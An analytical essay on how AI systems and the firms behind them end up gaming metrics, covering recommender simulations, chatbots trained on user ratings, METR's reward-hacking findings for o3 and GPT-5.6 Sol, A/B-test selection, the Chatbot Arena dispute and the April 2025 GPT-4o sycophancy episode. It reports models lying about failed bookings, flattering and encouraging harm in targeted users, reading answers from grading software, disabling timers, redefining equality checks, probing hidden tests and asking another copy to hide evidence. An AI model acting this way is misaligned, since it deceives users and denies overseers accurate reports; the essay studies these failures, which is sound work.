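Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their learner with a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best-performing source. The crude policy earned similar rewards with much less manipulation. They find it alarming that the learner still kept settling on the manipulative strategy. But the similar rewards also suggest that the manipulation may not have gained very much, and a small gain could be hard for a learner to find in a live system with noisy data.

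Both studies used only simulated users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that theirs adds little to what is known about real settings. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice. By then, researchers had shown that learning algorithms could acquire the strategy, and large platforms were using related algorithms, but nobody had shown that a live recommender had acquired it.

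### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Experiments on chatbots use simulated users too, but the strategies are easier to recognize because they appear in plain text. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. The model talked with users played by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made responses like the approved ones more likely and responses like the rejected ones less likely. The cycle repeated with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

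In one set of conversations, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a thumbs down if the chatbot mentions the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as though it had not yet tried to book. In other settings it encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and agreed with users' political views however extreme. Such agreement is a form of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

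Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles even though the training method explored only by random sampling. The chatbot learned to lie about bookings without any engineer writing a rule telling it to. Some sampled replies happened to be more misleading than others, the simulated users preferred them, and training made them more common.

Williams and colleagues then used more realistic ratings, with only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations giving a thumbs up to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

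The attempted fixes help identify the optimizer. In one experiment, another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped learning to lie but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Changing what training rewarded changed the strategy, so the training process passes the counterfactual test. A finished chatbot wouldn't pass, because it is frozen. At run time it does choose whom to manipulate, but it does this by recognizing cues it learned earlier and doesn't monitor its ratings.

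Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it openly considered manipulating users for their own benefit. Written reasoning can differ from the process that produced an answer, so this may not be evidence of a plan, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

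The same harms appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The main weakness is that the feedback was invented. The researchers call one of their four settings, in which the user acts on harmful advice and then rates the chatbot more kindly, unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and co-authors that found milder forms of the effect with human raters. The nearest case from real use is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, to which both training and the firm's own selection contributed.

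### Raising a score at run time

A model can game a metric without further training if it can see its score, or work out how it will be scored, and act on what it finds. Suppose a language model writes social media posts for a shop. Each morning it receives the previous posts, the number of replies each one drew, and an instruction to do better. If a rude post drew the most replies, the next one may be ruder. The model's weights stay the same, and its behavior changes because the past results are in its instructions, whereas a recommender's behavior changes through nightly retraining. If polite posts had drawn more replies, the model would probably have become more polite.

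The clearest documented examples involve coding agents in tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's model o3 handled several software tasks. One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The grading software calculated the correct answer, ran o3's program and compared the two. o3's program searched the running grading software for the answer already calculated there and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison between its output and the right answer came out true.

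How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of them. One likely reason is that the model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. But METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder, and that they used different supporting software. The counts are probably too low. On runs from another model, METR's two detection methods found five cases of reward hacking between them and agreed on only two.

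o3's behaviour seems to combine a trained habit with run-time optimization. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so the tendency to cheat must have come from somewhere else, presumably from training on similar tasks in which cheating had paid. One programming task supports this. The agent often assumed that the answers were available to it and wrote code to read them, when in fact there were no answers to read. That looks like habit. On the graphics task, however, o3 had to discover how that particular grading software stored its answer and measured time. Training may have supplied the tendency to look for a shortcut, but o3 worked out this shortcut while it was running.

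Misunderstanding the task explains little of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also added instructions to one RE-Bench task, such as telling the model not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times, but the instructions made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as help for scientists doing research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes that the model could probably tell the scenario was artificial.

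### One model, three time horizons

A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated enough to spoil the measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

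| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine where a model's success rate falls to half. If the cheating runs on those tasks count as successes, the horizon moves far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. If METR discards them, several of the most informative tasks have no data left, so the interval becomes enormous. The standard method is also biased, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It used other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model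 was not far ahead of its rivals.

The intermediate submissions are closer to pure run-time optimization than anything in the recommender studies, because this kind of exploit lets the model act on the grading system, learn about it and use what it learns in its next attempt. METR warns that cheating rates also depend on the wording of its tasks and the prompts in its agent software, so they are not a fixed property of the model.

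All these results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from tests. The incidents in METR's 2026 post that come closest to real use are ones OpenAI found while monitoring the model's use inside the company. They included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR doesn't say whether the model was trying to raise a score in those incidents, so they are weak evidence of metric gaming. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

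METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The booking chatbot is some evidence for this concern, because filtering its training data led it to learn a less obvious way to please users. If a detector's results are used in training, the detector becomes part of the metric, and the model can learn to evade it. The risk is greater when agents run the experiments that people use to judge them.

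### Did the people who wrote the metric do the optimizing?

People chose every metric in these cases, so one could argue that the models only did what they were told and that whoever wrote the instructions was doing the optimizing.

However, choosing a metric is different from finding a way to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender that could raise its accuracy by driving users away, and remark that "we only told it about the ends". Its designers had left the means open. They could have forbidden in advance only the bad methods they had thought of, and a search through millions of possibilities is useful because it finds things its designers have not thought of.

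The experiments also allow a more direct check, because they keep the metric the same and change who pursues it. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic and long-run recommenders both earned points for engagement, but the long-run one changed users' tastes much more. METR paid human programmers for high scores on its tasks, so they too had a reason to cheat. It knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did, though a few had used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late. If the metric alone explained the cheating, people and models should have behaved more alike.

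The objection is stronger for some of these cases than for others. In both recommender simulations, the researchers deliberately built a world in which changing people's tastes would earn reward, so the learner found a strategy they had made available. Williams and colleagues likewise decided which harmful replies would earn a thumbs up, although they left the model to discover how to get it. METR had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating. Nobody there wanted the graphics program to copy its answer from the grading software, but o3 found a way to do it without help from a product manager or a content creator. The failure would have happened even if no such outsider had been able to respond to the score.

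People become more responsible for an exploit once they know about it. An engineer may write a faulty scoring function by mistake, and the model may then find the fault through its own search. But if the firm sees the exploit in its test results and releases the model because its score is high, the firm has also selected the exploit.

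## When the firm optimizes through A/B tests

A firm can also select a harmful behaviour that nobody there has noticed. If it always releases the version of a product that scores best, and the behaviour raises the score, the behaviour will end up in the product even though no engineer wanted it and no model was optimizing the score.

### From one winner to the next

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot whose weights are frozen. Staff write several variants of the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. One is meant to produce shorter answers, another a warmer tone, and another a follow-up question at the end of every answer. The company randomly assigns a million users to each variant and a million more to the current version, known as the control. Because assignment is random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

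After a week, 40.0% of the control group and 40.3% of the users who got follow-up questions have come back. In groups this large, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so the difference is almost certainly real. With 10,000 users in each group, the typical chance gap would be 0.7 points, and the firm could not have distinguished a 0.3-point difference from chance.

The company then applies its launch rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules that technology firms commonly use. The simplest is to launch the variant with the largest effect on a "north star" metric, such as long-term retention or revenue. Many firms also require the gain to be statistically significant, or base the decision on a proxy that responds faster than the north star. Some add guardrail metrics, which block a launch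 if something else, such as the number of app crashes, gets worse. When Facebook refused to launch a fix because it reduced meaningful social interactions, that metric worked like a guardrail, even though it was behind the problem the fix addressed.

The follow-up question wins and becomes part of the control, and staff build next month's variants on top of it. The next winner may flatter users slightly, and the one after that may ask about their personal lives. Within a year the company could have a chatbot that is very good at keeping people talking, even though the chatbot never had access to the return rate and its weights never changed. The chatbot fails the counterfactual test, because it would go on asking follow-up questions if they started to drive people away. The company passes, because it would probably have dropped the question in the first round if it had scored variants by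 how quickly users finished their tasks.

This resembles an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes and repeats. Neither process requires a candidate to want anything. But an evolutionary algorithm makes its changes at random, whereas product staff propose changes they expect to work, so they do some of the search before the test starts. Managers can also overrule a result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that experimental estimates are only one of several inputs to a launch decision.

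### How much a launch decision can select

Information theory gives a rough measure of the optimization pressure from A/B tests. A yes/no launch decision carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a firm launches one variant in ten, each decision carries about 0.47 bits on average. An A/B test reduces ten million clicks to one such decision, while nightly retraining on the same clicks can use each one to adjust millions of weights.

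Choosing the best of several variants is more selective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a similar choice, in which software generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one that scores highest. They measured how far this moves the output from the model's usual output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and used the formula

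KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The formula comes from ranking every possible candidate by the share u of candidates that it beats. For a single random draw, all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Picking the best of n multiplies the likelihood of a candidate at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners. Since log u averages −1/n among winners, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This result is exact if candidates never tie and an upper limit if they can. For example, choosing among twenty identical variants gives a divergence of zero.

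Choosing the best of 20 moves the distribution by at most 2.05 nats, or just under 3 bits. Even choosing the best of 1,000 moves it by at most 5.9 nats.

The analogy with product testing has limits. The language model's answers were independent samples from one fixed source. Engineers' variants are few, deliberate and often alike, and every launch changes the starting point for the next batch, so nobody can simply add up the nats over a year of launches. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve a similar effect. The number of nats indicates how selective a choice was but not how much damage it did, because a small, well-aimed shift can change behaviour a great deal and a large one may have nothing to do with the score.

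### The winner's curse

Selecting variants by a flawed metric also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose each variant's score is its true effect on the goal plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of 20 variants scores about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 on average.

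The winning variant's expected effect on the goal is only 1.32. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected share of a winning score that reflects the goal is the variance of the goal divided by the combined variance of goal and error. Here that is 1/(1 + 1), or half.

| Variants tested | Largest shift, in nats | Winner's score on the metric | Winner's effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
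| 20 | 2.05 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the best of 20 scores 5.90 on the metric and 0.59 on the goal. So with a noisier metric, the winner's measured score is higher, but the resulting product is worse.

The error may have come from chance, because the group that got the winner happened to contain keener users. If so, a second test with new users will reveal it by giving a score of about 1.32. But follow-up questions bring people back whether or not they help anybody, so the error may instead be a lasting mismatch between metric and goal. In that case, a second and third test will show 2.64 again. Only this lasting kind of error is metric gaming, and collecting more data makes the firm more confident in the misleading result.

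Most statistical work on the winner's curse deals with overestimates that arise by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that an inflated estimate need not lead to a bad launch, because the loss from launching the wrong variant depends on which variant the firm picked, not on how much it overestimated that variant's effect. The inflation does more harm when firms add up their wins. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes companies that total the effects of launches, for instance by business unit, to decide where to invest. The bias is typically larger with noisier tests and stricter launch thresholds, and it is worst when true effects are small. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen (2018) examined how adding up only the significant results inflates such totals and proposed a correction.

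Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove the bias, and it can lead a firm to choose the wrong proxy. Chou and colleagues analyse a rule that launches a variant whenever the proxy goes up. The rule's true benefit is proportional to C, the covariance between variants' true effects on the proxy and on the north star. A simple estimate from past tests is proportional to

C + 2c/M

Here c is the covariance between the two metrics among individual users, and M is the number of users in each group. The paper's example of a bad proxy is clickbait. Engaged users tend to stay longer anyway, so c is large, but adding clickbait doesn't make anyone stay, so C is small. By chance, some test groups contain more engaged users, which raises both metrics and makes the proxy look useful. In the simulation's default settings, with a million users per group, the extra term equals C, so the simple estimate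 is twice the true value.

Their solution is to split the users in each test into several parts, choose the winner using all parts but one, and measure its benefit on the part left out. They applied this to 123 past tests at Netflix and estimated that a new launch rule would have produced 33% more gain in the north star metric. The result fell short of the usual standard for significance (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09), but Netflix adopted the rule. In effect, Netflix was running another outer loop that selected among launch rules. The correction removes luck from the comparison but doesn't test whether the north star metric itself is good for subscribers.

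### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, involves both chance and mismatch. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. Companies use high rankings as advertising.

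*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only their preferred variant's score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google tested 10. Academic laboratories tested none during the monitored period, January to March 2025. A later version of the paper's abstract reports that the provider with 27 private variants made one model public, which ranked second.

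Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of testing several variants, but the May 2025 version of their paper gives inconsistent results. In the summary of findings, they report that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text they report that 20 variants add about 50. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

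They also ran a live experiment, entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. It put the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the effect fades as fresh votes come in. It noted that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. It also said that a policy published in March 2024 lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows. A linked technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation mixed sampling noise with real differences between variants, and argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

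LMArena is largely right about the noise. The 17-point gap between identical models mostly reflects uncertainty in their scores, since each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The intervals for the two larger models also overlap slightly. Fresh votes should remove the part of the advantage that comes from noise, and by September 2025 LMArena's policy was to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes had arrived after its release. The criticism that the simulation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model seems to concern an earlier version, since the May text describes simulated contests scored with that model.

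New votes won't correct the score of a variant that really is better at pleasing voters, however. If voters prefer confident or flattering answers to accurate ones, a company that picks the best of 27 variants will tend to pick one that gives such answers, and that variant will keep its score. LMArena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models to optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", which is true to the extent that voters prefer better answers.

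When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, and so is a poor guide to the live leaderboard. That is a fair reason to doubt that the gain would be as large there. But the result still suggests that a model can get better at Arena-style prompts without improving much at other tasks.

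Neither side was neutral. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### An outer loop and short-sighted learners

The winner's curse example compares variants at a single moment, but real tests last days or months, and a variant can change its users in that time. Choosing between variants is an outer loop around the learner, and it may reward such a change even if the learner isn't optimizing for it. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of effect with population-based training, an outer loop that copies high-scoring learners over low-scoring ones.

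Their clearest experiment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by 1/2, whatever it did last round, but lowers its next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 a round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues deliberately gave the learners a discount factor of zero, so training ignored later rewards. Trained on their own, the learners almost always learned to defect, as intended. When the researchers added population-based training, large groups of learners often came to cooperate.

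Population-based training selects for cooperation here even though no part of the system plans ahead. It compares the learners' rewards in the last round of each interval. By then, a learner that has been cooperating receives 0 and one that has been defecting receives −1/2, so the cooperator's weights get copied. Cooperation produces the higher reward, but Krueger and colleagues count it as a failure because they are testing whether a learner meant to ignore the future has started to give up immediate reward for later reward. A recommender might do this by changing its audience.

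Larger populations and shorter intervals between copying made cooperation more common. Cooperation sometimes appeared even when copying happened after every round of the game, which a longer view of rewards can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the method was also exploiting a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and is receiving the benefit. Two control experiments supported both explanations. When reinforcement learning replaced population-based training as the outer loop, the learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. In the other experiment, a short-sighted Q-learner with no outer loop was given an artificial bad memory of defecting at the start, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. It rarely changed its move, so it tended to compare repeated cooperation (0) with repeated defection (−1/2). Without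 the artificial memory, it always learned to defect.

In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers each round. Both averaged zero, so guessing zero for each minimized the expected squared error in that round. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number removed the randomness from the first number in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 added about 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error and reduced the next round's by the full variance of the first number. Ordinary training kept the guess for the second number near zero, while population-based training with large groups often raised it.

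The third experiment was a toy recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a type of user always increased their interest in its topic, and also changed how often they visited, depending on how much they already liked the topic. A small neural network predicted which article the user would click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 of these learners side by side, and gave each learner its own copy of the users. In the runs with population-based training, more accurate learners were copied over less accurate ones every ten steps.

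The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Better recommenders would be expected to cause some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. In that comparison, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, apparently because only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. Below 60%, population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training.

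Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever rival moves in next, so the cooperator no longer looks better than the others. In the game and the number-guessing test, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels, although small groups with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender, it did not noticeably reduce the shift, and it made learning harder when there was no outer loop. They think the method was unsuitable there because the copies had drifted apart, and the best recommendations for one audience were wrong for the next.

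The researchers built the shifting audience into their simulation, so the experiment can't show that live recommenders behave this way. It does show that keeping models short-sighted isn't enough if the firm then selects among them by how they score after their users have changed. A firm could imitate context swapping by moving users between variants during a test, but this would hide lasting improvements as well as lasting harm.

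### Short tests that misled their designers

Industry evidence suggests that effects measured in A/B tests rarely reverse over time. Most tests last from three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, while firms care about outcomes over quarters or years. Their participants mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad in the long run. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

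The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, among them changes to content quality, which is where metric gaming would be most likely.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for clickbait and similar content for some users | After a month, higher activity by most metrics, with impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, lower activity |
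| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent | After a year, more time spent |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time up |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent refining queries | Users gradually came back less often |

Facebook would have removed its clickbait penalties if it had decided after a month, and YouTube would have kept tabloid videos near the top if it had decided after three weeks. This can happen even if no model has learned that people are drawn to clickbait, because the firm chooses the variant that wins the test, in this case a ranking with weaker penalties.

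These cases are probably not typical. Participants thought the public literature overstates reversals because they make better stories. But firms usually end very bad tests early and save long ones for important changes, so the long-run record is a selected sample too. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is still scarce.

Most of the corrections try to predict long-run effects better. The simplest uses the short-run effect on a metric as the estimate of the long-run effect on that metric, and participants found it hard to improve on. More elaborate methods combine several early signals into one prediction, known as a surrogate index. Participants preferred to learn these combinations from past experiments because ordinary usage data are misleading. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such data sometimes got the direction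 of the long-run effect wrong.

This kind of prediction can also become a target. One participant described a firm that finds, in past tests, that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. A team could then raise 7-day engagement by sending people a notification every seven days, and it would no longer predict 60-day engagement. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a firm can run only a few.

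Longer tests help with clickbait, which eventually drives people away, but not with a product that harms people and still keeps them. All these corrections are designed to predict long-term *business* outcomes, and a chatbot that makes its users lonely and dependent might have very high two-year retention. A longer test would also give that dependence more time to develop and count in the chatbot's favour, much as population-based training rewarded learners for conditions they had created.

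### Is the pressure too weak to matter?

One could object that A/B testing exerts little selection pressure. Each decision provides at most one bit of information, and most effects are tiny. The firm can choose only among variants somebody has proposed, so testing is unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy like o3's search through its grading software.

Firms run very many tests and build on the winners. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Building on winners gains more than testing the same number of variants at once. With a perfectly accurate metric, the best of 200 variants tested at once will be about 2.7 standard deviations better than average. If the firm instead tests ten rounds of 20, building each new round around the previous winner, it gains about 10 × 1.87 = 18.7 standard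 deviations. Even picking the best of a million variants tested at once gains only about 4.9.

That calculation is too generous because it assumes that each winner leaves as much room for improvement as the last, whereas real gains tend to run out. The thousands of tests also cover different things, such as prices, page layouts and loading times, and many of their effects have nothing to do with how a product treats its users. The pressure adds up only to the extent that the tests push in the same direction. A shared launch rule makes this more likely. If every team must show a gain in retention, hundreds of small decisions can move a product in a direction no one chose.

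It is hard to say how far this has gone in practice. The paper by Sigerson and colleagues covers only the long-run effects of single changes. It leaves out methods for estimating the combined effect of many launches, which is the quantity in dispute. For an ordinary product built from small changes, it is reasonable to conclude that A/B testing can slowly produce engagement-seeking behaviour, and that a manager who looks at the accumulated result has many chances to stop it.

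The objection is weakest when the variants are newly trained models. A model may already have learned in training to please users at their expense, as the GPT-4o update had before OpenAI launched it in April 2025. The behaviour then doesn't have to be discovered through the A/B test, and one bit, whether to launch the model, is enough to release the behaviour to everyone.

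## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training and selection together

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and managers then launched it largely because test users liked it. The released model could not adapt to its ratings, so the optimizing happened in training and in the company's choice of version. Working out how much each contributed is much harder.

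Most of the evidence comes from two accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a post-mortem dated 2 May, a week after the update's release. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation from November. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

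### From many candidates to HH

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI updated it every few months. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

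Engineers produced many candidates with slightly different recipes. One, known internally as HH, won the A/B test. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave it a "vibe check."

| Stage | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New reward from thumbs ratings, alongside other changes | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
| First cut | Good results on offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Many candidates reduced to a handful by intelligence and safety scores |
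| A/B test | The few users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were likelier to return daily (four employees) |
| Hands-on review | Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off | HH felt off (one member of Model Behavior) |
| Decision | Launch, because of users' positive signals | Performance metrics prevailed over the team's objection |

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began fully restoring GG, the version from late March.

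The two accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. The difference matters because a manager who overrules vague unease about tone makes a different mistake from one who overrules a specific complaint about flattery.

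### What the new reward added

OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer to the café question scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user approval would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would lead the model to favor the flattering answer. Removing either change would prevent the failure, so the whole failure could fairly be attributed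 to each of them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. Teams met in a "war room" on the Monday, examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also thinks the reward from user ratings was probably too easy to exploit. He cites John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT's users do both, so they are rating flattery directed at themselves.

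Even without the thumbs reward, OpenAI would probably have had a flattering candidate, though perhaps a milder one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. If the thumbs reward was new in April, GG's flattery must have come from something else. In March, Altman and other leaders also received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

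An earlier use of user feedback is a plausible source. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues (reposted by Low, 2025), described a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained models on those choices. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

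Even the use of thumbs data may not have been new. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, described thumbs feedback as one of the signals the company uses to shape its models, without limiting this to the April update. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI may have used them before, but less directly.

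The most useful evidence would be a comparison of HH with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't report such a comparison, or how much the losing candidates flattered people. If those candidates were trained with the same reward and flattered much less, the choice of HH mattered more. If they flattered about as much as HH, training had caused most of the flattery before the A/B test began.

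### What the A/B result decided

OpenAI says it weighed HH's good evaluations and A/B results against the testers' unease and launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It almost certainly would not have launched HH if those users had disliked it.

Without any A/B test, OpenAI would probably have released HH or one of the other finalists, since those had also scored well on intelligence and safety. Whether users would have been better off depends on how much the other finalists flattered them, which the public record doesn't show.

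The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing that the training rewarded. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns among its A/B metrics. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The lack of any measure of flattery was probably a more serious gap than the length of the test, since users noticed the flattery almost immediately after launch. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests that a longer test might also have helped.

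The claim that HH also won on daily return comes from the four employees. It fits what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times about the company's growing use of such metrics. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, and Turley recalled that some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company looks at this rate because it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

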